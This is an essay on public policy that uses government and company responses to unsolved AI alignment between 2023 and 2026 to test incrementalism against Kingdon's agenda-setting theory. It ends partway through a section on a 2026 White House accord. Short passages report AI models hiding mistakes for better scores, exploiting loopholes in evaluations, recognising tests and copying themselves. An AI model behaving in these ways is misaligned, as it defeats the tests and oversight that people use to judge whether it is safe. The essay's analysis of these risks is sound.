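# Government responses to unsolved frontier-AI safety, 2023–2025, as a test of incrementalism

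## What does incrementalism predict, and how can this record test it?

Incrementalism is the theory that government officials who face a complex problem rarely work out a complete solution. Instead, they change existing policy a little, watch what happens and change it again. *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), by the political scientist Charles Lindblom, is the theory's best-known statement. Scholars have since treated incrementalism both as a description of what governments do and as advice on what they ought to do.

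The problem that governments faced from 2023 is a hard case for incrementalism. Companies were building AI systems that were quickly becoming more capable, and nobody knew how to make them reliably pursue the goals people intended. Governments could not choose the best remedy because no remedy existed. Research on how issues reach government agendas suggests that governments would neglect such a problem, while incrementalism suggests that they would take small steps and correct them. The measures governments took between 2023 and 2025, and what happened to those measures up to December 2026, can be used to compare the two expectations.

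### Frontier AI and alignment

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train these models instead of writing rules for their behaviour. An automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model's outputs resemble good examples or score well with a grader. Developers can observe how the model behaves, but they only partly understand its inner workings. Alignment is the task of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. It is difficult because a model can score well in ways its developers would not have chosen, or behave well in training but differently in situations that training didn't cover. Alignment is unsolved in the sense that researchers have methods that improve the behaviour of existing models, but know of none that they expect to work for much more capable ones.

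Two technical terms recur in the laws and promises of the period. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. Testers might check whether a model can break into a practice computer network, or whether it hides a mistake when doing so would earn a better score. An evaluation can reveal a danger without removing it. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, such as 10^26 arithmetic operations, above which a rule applies to a model. Compute thresholds appeal to lawmakers because a developer can estimate the number of operations before training begins, when there is no model to test yet. The number is only a rough guide to what the finished model can do.

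### Root and branch

Lindblom described two ways an administrator could set policy on inflation. Under the root method, so called because it starts from fundamentals each time, the administrator would list every relevant value in order of importance, such as full employment, reasonable profits, protection of small savings and avoiding a stock market crash. The administrator would then rate every possible outcome by how much of each value it secured, and systematically compare all the alternatives, from abolishing prices and markets to removing every public control. Under the branch method, the administrator picks one fairly simple goal, keeping prices level, and considers a few complications such as employment but disregards most other values. The administrator then compares a handful of options close to current policy.

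The Texas Politics Project's *Theory and Reality in Public Policy Formation* sets out Lindblom's reasons for thinking that administrators do not really use the root method. Values are hard to rank, since nobody can say with certainty whether a balanced budget matters more than spending on schools. Means and ends are hard to separate, since one party may see a mass-transit line as a cure for congestion and another may see it as a goal in itself. No formula adds up the preferences of citizens, private organisations and legislators, and examining every option would take more work than a busy office could manage. Considering only policies that differ slightly from those in force reduces both the number of options and the research each one needs. In *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures*, Lindblom observed that Congress, similarly, does not usually weigh a programme's costs and benefits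 systematically when it authorises the money.

The methods also differ in what counts as a good policy. According to the comparison in the University of Utah's *"Muddling Through"?*, a user of the root method has to show that a policy is the best means to an agreed end, while the branch method requires only that analysts agree on the policy, even if they disagree about its purpose. In AI policy, an official worried about cyberattacks and another worried about losing control of AI systems can both support a programme of model testing, though they would never agree on how to rank the two dangers.

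Lindblom knew that analysis of this kind leaves out important outcomes, alternatives and values. *Assessing incrementalism* recounts his defence that every important value has a watchdog. Groups that a policy harms will complain, he argued, other groups will respond, and their bargaining will take account of society's values more comprehensively than any single planner could. Because this process starts with complaints, it depends on somebody noticing the harm.

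Incrementalism also depends on what happens after the first step. Lindblom wrote that governments make and remake policy endlessly (quoted in Lofgren 2020), and he saw several advantages in doing this through small steps. Officials know roughly what a further step will do because they have watched similar ones, and they need not make predictions beyond anyone's knowledge. Each new step tests the forecast behind the last. If a step turns out to be a mistake, officials can remedy it more quickly than if policy moved in large, infrequent jumps.

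Incrementalism requires governments to learn from each small step, so passing one minor rule and never reviewing it does not qualify. The University of Utah page recommends writing measures of success into a programme, setting points for review, and keeping future options open until officials understand the situation better. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) describes "salami tactics", in which advocates cut a complex reform into slices. In a related strategy, they propose one piece at a time so that decision-makers commit to each before they can see the full scope of the change. The resulting series of laws would look incremental, but the advocates would have known their goal from the start and learned nothing along the way.

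Davis (2013), in *Incrementalism (or muddling through)*, treats the speed of change as the size of the steps multiplied by their frequency, so frequent minor changes can transform a policy sooner than a rare major one. Testing the theory therefore requires a sequence of measures, because a single measure can neither confirm nor refute it.

As for doing nothing, it falls outside the theory altogether. Incrementalism implies some change, a point that *Lindblom's lament* uses to separate it from the plain persistence of the status quo. (Whether muddling through is also good advice is a separate dispute, in which Lindblom answered his critics in 1979.)

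### Problems without solutions

The expectation of neglect comes from *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the American political scientist John Kingdon. He wanted to know why officials take up some subjects and ignore others that are just as serious. According to Mucciaroni, Kingdon based his answer on interviews with more than 240 people involved in federal policy-making in Washington, mostly in transport and health.

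Kingdon described three streams that flow through government more or less independently. In the problem stream, people come to see conditions such as a rising accident rate as problems that government should address. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals. The politics stream consists of elections, changes in the public mood and pressure from organised interests. Major change becomes likely when the three streams come together and a "policy entrepreneur", a persistent, well-connected advocate, is there to attach a proposal to the problem. The streams come together during a short "policy window", which a crisis or a change of government may open.

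The proposals usually have to exist already. Kingdon, in the extracts that make up the University of Utah's *Garbage Can*, describes specialists who circulate papers, give testimony and revise each other's ideas in a process that can take years. Attention moves much faster, and by the time experts have designed a remedy from scratch, officials are looking at something else. Officials may therefore not keep their attention on a problem unless they already know of a solution to it, as Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out in *Multiple streams analysis*. Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer (2022), in *Travelling Far and Wide?*, likewise list a viable proposal among the conditions for a change in the agenda. A proposal has a better chance of counting as viable if it is affordable, fits the values of the specialists, can find a majority and, most important here, is technically feasible, meaning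 that it would work if a government carried it out. No expert could say that of any proposal for alignment. On this reading, the warnings of 2023 should have produced a burst of concern and then very little.

A fair test, however, has to allow for Kingdon's qualifications. He distinguished the subjects officials are paying attention to from the shorter list of subjects they are about to decide on. A problem can get onto the longer list without a proposal attached, so speeches, hearings and summits about uncontrolled AI would easily fit his account, while laws and budgets would be harder to explain. He also treated neglect as likely rather than certain. Herweg and colleagues point out that a change may not follow even when all three streams are ready, and that a government is very likely to act on a problem that seems to threaten its re-election. Dolan (2021), in *Multiple Partial Couplings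 in the Multiple Streams Framework*, argues from a case study of climate change adaptation that advocates can join the streams through several partial couplings, which suggests that a problem may advance piece by piece.

The most important qualification is that by "solution" Kingdon meant a policy proposal that specialists and officials regard as workable, even if it would not make the problem go away. People have often developed such proposals for another purpose, such as winning an election, justifying an agency or dealing with an earlier problem. A duty to report safety tests is a solution in this sense, even though no test makes a model safe. The prediction therefore has two versions. In the strict version, a government with no method for aligning AI makes no decision about alignment. In the loose version, it chooses from whatever proposals are available, whether or not they address the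 central problem. The strict version is easier to refute, but the loose one is probably closer to what Kingdon believed.

Kingdon studied whether a problem reaches the point of decision, and Lindblom studied the shape of the decision once officials make it, so their theories mostly do not compete. They disagree about problems that nobody can solve. Kingdon treats the lack of a remedy as a serious handicap, while Lindblom treats it as the normal condition of government, because his administrator never expects a final resolution and can act without one.

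### Four outcomes and four questions

Loose definitions would spoil the comparison. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis found 334 articles from 2014 to 2022 that applied Kingdon's framework, and they repeat an earlier review's complaint that the framework's users share a vocabulary but not definitions. Signé reports a standing doubt about whether the framework yields testable hypotheses or only describes events after the fact. "Small" in Lindblom's theory is no more exact, so it helps to fix the possible outcomes before looking at the record.

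Neglect means that no public decision, money or rule follows from the warning. A symbolic step shows concern but changes neither what developers do nor what the state knows. A small step changes existing policy only slightly, is easy to undo and provides information for the next measure. A large step imposes a new kind of binding duty or power and is hard to undo. Political scientists also call a symbolic step a placebo policy. It appeals most to officials who are under pressure to respond but have nothing effective to offer, as governments were on alignment. Kingdon built on research that had already described this motive in large organisations, where policymakers sometimes, as Cairney and Zahariadis put it, "just want to look busy and decisive".

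Four questions, put to every measure, sort it into one of these outcomes and show whether it belongs to a process of correction.

- How far did the measure depart from existing policy? Guidance under an old statute is a short way from what came before. A power to forbid the release of a model would be a long way.
- How cheaply could a government undo it? A minister can withdraw a policy paper in an afternoon, whereas a treaty or a new regulator with hundreds of staff creates people and interests that resist removal. Cheapness has a drawback, because a measure that is easy to correct is also easy for the next government to abolish.
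- Did it produce information that later decisions used? The last four words carry the weight. Reports that pile up unread do not count.
- Did its makers aim at alignment, or at something easier nearby? Protecting a model's files from thieves, labelling AI-made images and testing whether a model can help to build a weapon all have known methods, at least in outline. Research into why models pursue unintended goals, or a test of whether they do so, goes to alignment itself.

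England's plastic bag charge shows how these questions work outside AI. In October 2015 the British government required large retailers in England to charge at least 5 pence for a single-use plastic bag. This was a small departure, since Wales, Northern Ireland and Scotland already had such charges. It would also have been easy to undo, because ministers had made the charge by an order under an existing act and could have ended it with another. Retailers had to report how many bags they sold, and the reported number fell steeply. The government cited that fall when it doubled the charge and extended it to small shops in May 2021, so it did use the information in a later decision. The charge was less well aimed, since bags are a small part of plastic waste and the order left most packaging alone. It was a small step in a properly incremental sequence, but it addressed an easier problem related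 to the larger one. Merely urging shoppers to bring their own bags, and counting nothing, would have been a symbolic step, while banning all disposable packaging and creating an inspectorate to enforce the ban would have been a large one.

Some measures will be incremental by one test but not by another. A law can change very little and still be hard to repeal, while a voluntary commitment can be dropped without a vote even if it departs far from past practice. In such cases, the results of the separate tests are more informative than a single label.

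### What would count against each theory

The table sets out the main patterns that the record might show. "Neglect" here is the strict version of the prediction, about alignment itself.

| Pattern in the record | Prediction of neglect | Incrementalism |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings, followed by no decision, money or rule | Supports it | Counts against it |
| Symbolic steps only | Largely supports it | Counts against it |
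| Small steps, all aimed at easier problems nearby | Supports it for alignment | Supports it if later steps correct earlier ones |
| Small steps aimed at alignment, with corrections from experience | Counts against it | Supports it strongly |
| Small steps that officials never revisit, or drop for unrelated reasons | Counts against it if the steps aimed at alignment | Supports smallness, counts against correction |
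| Early large steps aimed at alignment | Counts against it | Counts against it |

Small steps on nearby problems fit both theories. In the loose version of Kingdon's argument, officials pick up ready-made proposals, and in Lindblom's account, they never stray far from what they know. Only the later history can separate the two explanations. It would favour Lindblom if experience with an easy target led a government to take on problems closer to alignment, and Kingdon if governments stayed with the easy targets year after year while the warnings continued.

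Large steps would point to a different theory, punctuated equilibrium. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* presents it as the idea that the same institutions produce many small accommodations and also a significant number of radical departures. Policy changes suddenly after a long calm when people start to question its foundations. One sweeping statute among many minor measures would fit this theory better than pure incrementalism.

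A repeal is the kind of error correction Lindblom described if the government withdrew the rule because the reports showed it to be useless, but not if it did so because a rival party wrote the rule. The legal text of the repeal can be identical in both cases, so distinguishing them requires checking what evidence officials cited and whether it came from the operation of the rule.

Governments can also neglect a problem for reasons other than the lack of a solution. Signé describes a study by Schiff (2024) of attention to AI on social media and in Congress, which found that public discussion of AI's economic side influenced what policymakers attended to, but discussion of its ethical implications did not. A legislature might therefore have ignored alignment because voters talked about jobs. To credit Kingdon's theory, we would want signs that officials held back because they had no workable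 proposal.

The comparison is also small, because a few governments account for most of the measures. Those governments borrowed from one another, so similar laws are not independent confirmations. Measures that exist are easier to find than decisions that officials never took, so any list of measures understates neglect unless it includes failed bills and postponed rules. Correction also takes time. The bag charge ran for more than five years before ministers revised it, and the AI measures of 2023 were barely three years old at the end of 2026.

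## Were governments told that alignment was unsolved?

The comparison between neglect and incrementalism only works if governments knew that alignment was unsolved. Inaction by ministers who thought engineers had it under control would not show how governments treat unsolved problems. In 2023, British officials wrote that alignment was unsolved, and witnesses told American senators the same under oath. But both governments heard this alongside warnings about weapons, elections and jobs, and experts disagreed about how much it mattered.

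### The British discussion paper

*Frontier AI*, a discussion paper that UK government officials prepared in October 2023 for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, gave the clearest statement that alignment was unsolved. It called preventing AI systems from pursuing unintended goals "an unsolved research problem", and repeated the judgement when discussing loss of control. It explained that developers could teach a model its goals only indirectly and approximately, and that existing methods might not work for highly advanced systems. It added that even a technical solution would leave the difficulty that people's values vary widely.

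Testing could not make up for the lack of a method to guarantee a model's goals. Officials described safety testing as ad hoc, without established standards, scientific grounding or engineering best practice. Testers could examine a model's internals, but researchers had so far explained only a small fraction of the behaviour of toy models. They could also ask a model questions and observe what it did, but no set of questions can cover every situation the model will meet. Governments had little capacity to check models themselves. A minister who read the paper would have learned that developers could not guarantee a model's goals and that nobody could reliably check those goals from outside.

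The paper opens with a disclaimer that it does not represent government policy or the views of the eight experts who commented on it. It is therefore limited evidence of what ministers believed, but the warning plainly reached them, since the prime minister presented the material to the public as "our analysis".

Officials also described catastrophic loss of control as "hypothetical and hotly disputed", which is consistent with alignment being unsolved. To reduce human control, an AI system would need both a disposition to do so and enough capability to succeed against countermeasures. The unsolved problem concerned the disposition, since developers had no sure way to prevent unintended goals. Much of the dispute was about capability. The systems of 2023 were not capable enough, and many researchers, perhaps most, did not expect AI to match human performance generally within twenty years.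 Experts also disagreed about how likely an AI system was to seek control at all. Officials reported all these doubts, but expressed no doubt that developers lacked a reliable method for preventing unintended goals.

### Sunak's speech

In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, given at the Royal Society in London on 26 October, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak (2023) warned that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build and could help terrorists and criminals. In the most unlikely but extreme cases, he said, humanity could lose control of AI completely. He then read out a one-sentence statement, signed by hundreds of AI experts in May 2023, that called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included heads of leading AI companies, but the statement does not explain why AI poses this risk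 or mention alignment. It is therefore good evidence that governments were warned about AI, but not that they were told alignment was unsolved.

Sunak immediately reassured his audience that nobody needed to be "losing sleep" over this risk at present, and said that some experts thought it would never materialise. But he argued that leaders had a responsibility to act, because the consequences would be very serious and many developers had warned of it.

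He next complained that only the companies building AI were testing it for safety, which amounted to letting them mark their own homework. Yet he said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", and he announced no legal duty to submit models for outside testing. He explained that his government would always lean towards encouraging innovation, as a point of principle, and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand".

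Instead of laws, he proposed ways to learn more about AI. Britain would set up an AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) to examine new models for risks ranging from bias to the most extreme. The institute would build on a taskforce in which the government had already invested £100 million. He also proposed an international panel of experts, inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, to report on the state of AI science.

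Sunak was unusually open, for a head of government, in citing ignorance as a reason for a modest step. But he meant that officials did not understand what new models could do, which is a wider gap than the lack of an alignment method. Testing can narrow that gap without bringing alignment any closer. He never used the word "alignment" or called the problem unsolved. He also cited ignorance second, after a preference for innovation that he would presumably have held even if alignment had been solved.

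### What American senators heard

Senators had heard the point more bluntly three months earlier. On 25 July 2023 the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law heard from three witnesses, including Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, the technique behind current AI models. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) stated outright that the alignment problem was unsolved. He compared giving an AI system a goal to writing a contract. No contract can cover every circumstance, so the other party can keep to its letter while exploiting the gaps. He warned that engineers tend to close such gaps only after something has exploited them, and that with superhuman AI there might be only a few chances to get alignment right. If he was correct, learning from mistakes, on which incrementalism depends, could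 do extreme harm.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, agreed. In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), he wrote of a "current lack of understanding" of how to control machines that match or exceed human abilities in every relevant respect.

Witnesses made the same admission when questioned. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the official record, shows that the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, asked whether countermeasures against out-of-control AI were within human reach. Bengio recommended trying a range of approaches "because we don't know how to really do this". Russell said that "we haven't solved the problem yet" and contrasted AI with nuclear power, where regulators had raised the standard for designs from one major core accident every 10,000 years to one in 10 million years. He said they could do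 this because engineers understood the materials and designs, whereas the understanding of AI systems was still at an early stage.

The third witness, Amodei (2023), is chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, he put threats from autonomous AI among the long-term risks and judged them too abstract and distant to approach easily through policy. He suggested tackling them indirectly, by dealing first with more imminent risks as practice. He therefore spent most of his time on the danger that AI might help many more people carry out biological attacks within two or three years. He wanted every new model to pass safety tests before release, though he admitted that the science of testing was immature and that strict standards might slow AI development substantially.

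Amodei's advice is close to Lindblom's. He told senators that AI systems were hard to control, but he also told them to start with an easier problem nearby. This complicates the test, because a Congress that legislated only on biological weapons could have been following expert advice, whatever it thought about problems without solutions. Senators heard that afternoon that the problem had no solution, but they also heard that they could do a good deal about it. Between them, the three witnesses recommended licences, independent audits, recalls of dangerous systems and a new agency, and all three supported a duty to report incidents. Bengio's rough estimate was that the right regulation might make a rogue AI perhaps a hundred times less likely.

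The senators spent much of the afternoon on other subjects. Blumenthal first asked about threats to the 2024 election. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, asked about Google's stake in Anthropic, the supply of chips from Taiwan and the wages of Kenyan workers who had screened violent text for OpenAI. Amy Klobuchar asked about telephone scams and faked videos of politicians, and Marsha Blackburn asked about privacy and musicians' livelihoods. The Office of Senator Josh Hawley's publicity for the hearing, *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), likewise highlighted big technology companies, supply chains and jobs moving abroad.

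In December 2023 the Senate's leaders devoted a forum to the subject, entitled "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long studied the problem, offered the bleakest view. In *Written statement*, Bourgon (2023) told senators that humanity was "nowhere near solving" alignment and that building smarter-than-human AI without a solution would most likely lead to human extinction. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic was far less gloomy, but he did not claim to have a method either, and described his company's research as an effort "to discover how to train safe AI systems".

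### The Bletchley Declaration

Many more governments endorsed a weaker statement, the UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). In it, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, recognised that substantial risks might come from misuse or from "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They accepted that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, and that nobody fully understood what those models could do. They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies suited to their own circumstances, while considering the importance of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach.

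The governments that signed the Bletchley Declaration did not write in it that alignment was unsolved. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reported a "shared consensus", but only that the risk existed. The Declaration shows that governments other than the British and American ones knew of alignment as a source of danger, but not that they knew researchers had no remedy.

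### The International AI Safety Reports and the evidence dilemma

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific assessment, which Bengio agreed to lead. The *International AI Safety Report* first appeared in January 2025. The second edition (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) drew on more than 100 experts, including advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. It made no policy recommendations.

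The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects as well as more extreme dangers. The 2026 edition narrowed its focus to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, although it still covered fraud, cyberattacks and unemployment alongside loss of control.

The scientific assessment of alignment had barely changed since the British paper. Bengio and colleagues wrote that researchers "cannot yet reliably train AI systems to behave as intended", and gave much the same reason as the British officials.

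In 2023 officials had complained that tests lacked standards. Since the 2025 edition, models had also more often distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability might go undetected before release. On evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues still judged that AI systems lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control, but found that they were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously.

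They also described policymakers as facing an "evidence dilemma", because AI capabilities change quickly while evidence about risks and remedies arrives slowly. Acting early may entrench a measure that is ineffective or harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Suppose a legislature requires models to pass a particular safety test before release. If models learn to recognise the test, the results will still be reassuring but will mean little, and companies will have built their procedures around it. If the legislature waits for a test that models cannot recognise, developers will meanwhile release several generations of models that nobody has tested properly.

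An incrementalist would respond to the evidence dilemma by taking a step that is easy to undo and that produces some of the missing evidence, as Sunak's institute does. But the dilemma is mainly about not knowing how serious a risk is or whether a policy works, whereas alignment is unsolved because nobody knows how to make the technology safe. Better evidence could convince every government that the danger was real and still leave them without a remedy. Kingdon's theory is about governments that delay because they lack a solution, but a minister who cites the evidence dilemma to explain a delay may be waiting for proof.

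### How much the doubts weaken the test

The British and American governments were told that alignment was unsolved, and their officials received plainer warnings than those of any other country. British officials wrote in 2023 that the problem was unsolved, and US senators heard the same from academics and, in softer words, from a company building the technology. It is harder to tell how much the warning counted among everything else these officials heard.

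Governments heard the warning about alignment alongside warnings about misuse, bias and employment, so a general AI measure cannot count as a response to it. A law on faked election videos addresses some of what senators heard in July 2023, but has nothing to do with AI systems pursuing goals of their own. The boundary between alignment and easier problems is blurred because, as British officials pointed out, a biased model also behaves in ways its developers did not intend. Even so, a rule against discrimination in hiring software would be a poor test of whether governments will tackle a problem that nobody knows how to solve.

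Officials also drew different lessons from similar advice. Bengio reviewed the British paper and testified to the Senate, so his warnings were available to both governments. Blumenthal responded by calling for an agency to fund research into countermeasures, a task he compared to the Manhattan Project and the moon landings. Sunak emphasized that the extreme risks were unlikely and uncertain, and concluded that legislation should wait. If a government in Sunak's position did little, doubt about the danger would explain its inaction just as well as the lack of a remedy would.

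Governments were warned that alignment was unsolved, but they also heard that the danger might never arrive. The warnings alone therefore cannot show that governments neglected alignment because it was unsolved. The same doubts make any action they did take on alignment more informative, because a disputed danger with no known remedy should have been especially easy to ignore.

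## What did companies promise governments, and did they keep the promises?

On 21 July 2023, four days before Bengio, Russell and Amodei testified to the Senate, the White House announced that seven AI companies had made voluntary safety commitments. Governments collected similar promises at a summit in Seoul in 2024 and in Washington in 2026. Governments can obtain such promises quickly because they need no legislation, but the promises carry no penalty if broken. They count as small steps, rather than symbolic ones, only if they changed what companies did in practice.

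### The White House commitments of 2023

The first seven companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out eight things that each of them promised to do:

1. "red-team" its models, which means having staff and outside experts attack them deliberately to find dangerous abilities and weaknesses
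2. work towards sharing information about risks with other companies and with governments
3. protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that training produces, which anyone would need in order to run a copy of the model) from hackers and disloyal staff
4. reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses
5. develop watermarks or other ways to show that audio and images come from AI
6. publish reports on what its new models can do, where they fall short and what they are suitable for
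7. give priority to research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy
8. develop frontier AI to help with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Most of these promises concern problems adjacent to alignment. The first comes closest to alignment itself, because the companies agreed that red-teamers would pay significant attention to whether a model could copy itself and to what happened when it used tools or controlled physical systems. The companies also promised to support research into how models reach their decisions. None of them promised that its models would reliably pursue the goals people intended, and none could have kept such a promise. The eighth commitment is hardly about safety, since a company could largely meet it by building useful products.

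Where the commitments mentioned particular models, they covered only future models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4. This exempted the models people were already using, as well as any new model that improved on its maker's previous one without surpassing the best in the industry.

In September 2023 eight more companies signed: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. At the same time, the White House changed the commitments to cover any model more powerful than the most advanced one the signing company had produced. This closed a gap in the July wording, under which a company like Adobe could have signed without ever building a model that qualified. Some of the new signatories still had few weights to protect, because they mostly did not develop models. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

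Biden's officials presented the promises as temporary. They called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep them until regulations covered substantially the same issues. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), which announced the September round, described them as a "bridge to government action". A provisional measure with a planned successor is close to what Lindblom recommended. But an incremental policy also requires checking how the first step went, and the White House made very little provision for that. Fortune (2023) pointed out on the day of the announcement that some of the commitments called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the companies or hold them to account.

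### Scoring the 2023 promises

Academics eventually did some of the checking. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase from the original text. One indicator was whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats, and another was whether it reported its models' limitations. The researchers searched documents that the 16 companies had themselves released by 31 December 2024, ignoring leaks, press reports and outside analysis. A company earned a point for each indicator that its documents showed it had met. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

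The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%. Apple scored lowest at 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices were closer to what the White House had asked for. If they are right, the high scores partly reflect what leading developers would have done without any promise.

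Scores also varied widely between commitments. The average for securing model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (One passage of the study gives 22.9%, but the individual companies' scores fit the lower figure.) Only Anthropic had published evidence of a programme against insider threats. The average for labelling AI-made audio and images was 92%, but half the companies did not make models that generate them and received the points automatically.

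A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise. A zero on an indicator means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and only the sixth commitment was a promise to publish information. Companies also had good reasons to keep some information secret, since explaining in detail how they watch for spies among their staff would help spies avoid detection. The 17% for weight security therefore shows mainly that outsiders could not check whether companies were protecting their models, and is weak evidence that the models were badly protected.

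A company's silence is stronger evidence of a broken promise when the promise only works in public. A reward for reporting weaknesses is of little use if researchers cannot find out that it exists, yet eight of the 16 companies scored zero on that commitment. A company that promised to publish a report and did not publish it has broken its promise. OpenAI had a high overall score but missed two of the public reporting indicators, on its models' limitations and their appropriate uses.

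The scores can also overstate how well companies kept their promises. Wang and colleagues awarded points for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, received the point for protecting children because it worked with two charities, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they had a commercial reason to advertise anyway. The 53% is best read as a measure of how much compliance the public could verify, and the true rate could be higher or lower.

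The journalist Heikkilä reached similar conclusions using a different method. For an MIT Technology Review article on the first anniversary of the commitments, Heikkilä asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of the article, the replies contained evidence of red-teaming, watermarking and investment in safety research, but less evidence of progress on information sharing, reporting of weaknesses by outsiders and public reporting.

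Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with a government, because both had signed agreements letting the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly. Other companies may have shared information privately, but the White House had set up no system for monitoring whether companies kept their commitments.

### The Seoul commitments

In 2023, the G7 governments published an international code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Its 11 commitments cover subjects such as risk management and transparency, but companies did not sign up to it in the way they signed the White House list. In May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which were more specific than the White House commitments. Nine of the companies had signed both: Amazon, Anthropic,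 Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The others were G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.

The text, preserved in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), committed each company to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In the framework, the company would define thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced. It would assess its models against those thresholds, and explain which safeguards it would use to stay below them and what it would do if a model reached one. The companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold.

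OpenAI's framework, for example, sets two levels for each kind of danger. For biological and chemical threats, a model reaches the "High" level if it can meaningfully help a novice make a known weapon, and OpenAI will not release such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A model reaches the "Critical" level if, for instance, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI then also requires safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

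The promise not to develop a dangerous model was stronger than anything in the White House list, but the companies kept control of when it would apply. Each company set its own thresholds, with input from governments only "as appropriate", and could revise its approach later as long as it explained the change publicly. A company whose new model was about to cross a threshold could therefore move the threshold without breaking the letter of its promise. The freedom to revise had a legitimate use, because the science of testing was immature and early thresholds were bound to need correction. Outsiders had to judge for themselves whether a particular revision was such a correction or a way to avoid keeping the promise.

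### Who published a framework

The Seoul commitments were easier to check than the earlier ones because they had a deadline and required companies to publish something. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, graded the 16 original signatories shortly after the deadline of 10 February 2025. It found that ten, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. Six companies received an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. A company could publish a framework on time and still be counted among the ten if it omitted something it had promised to include. The Midas Project also criticised companies that had published frameworks, including OpenAI and Microsoft, for vague and incomplete risk thresholds.

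In December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with a published framework. METR, which evaluates frontier models, had compared only three such documents in August 2024. Ten of the twelve companies were original Seoul signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The other two, Magic and Nvidia, were among four companies that joined later.

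That left eight of the 20 signatories without the kind of framework they had promised. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published none: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing practices without issuing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung's framework was about AI that runs on its devices. These eight companies broke their promise, because they had committed to producing the document itself.

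Besides publishing frameworks, the companies had agreed in Seoul to stop developing or releasing a model if necessary. METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks gave conditions for halting a model's release and eight gave conditions for halting its development. Only six of the 16 original signatories (Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had published conditions for both, so the other ten had not fully explained when they would stop.

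All twelve frameworks provided for later updates, and several companies had already revised theirs. Lindblom described this kind of repeated adjustment, though here companies rather than governments were making it.

### The 2026 Accord

Biden's officials had expected laws to replace the 2023 promises. Three years later, the White House responded to a series of safety failures by obtaining new promises. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed both earlier sets of commitments, attended but did not sign, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

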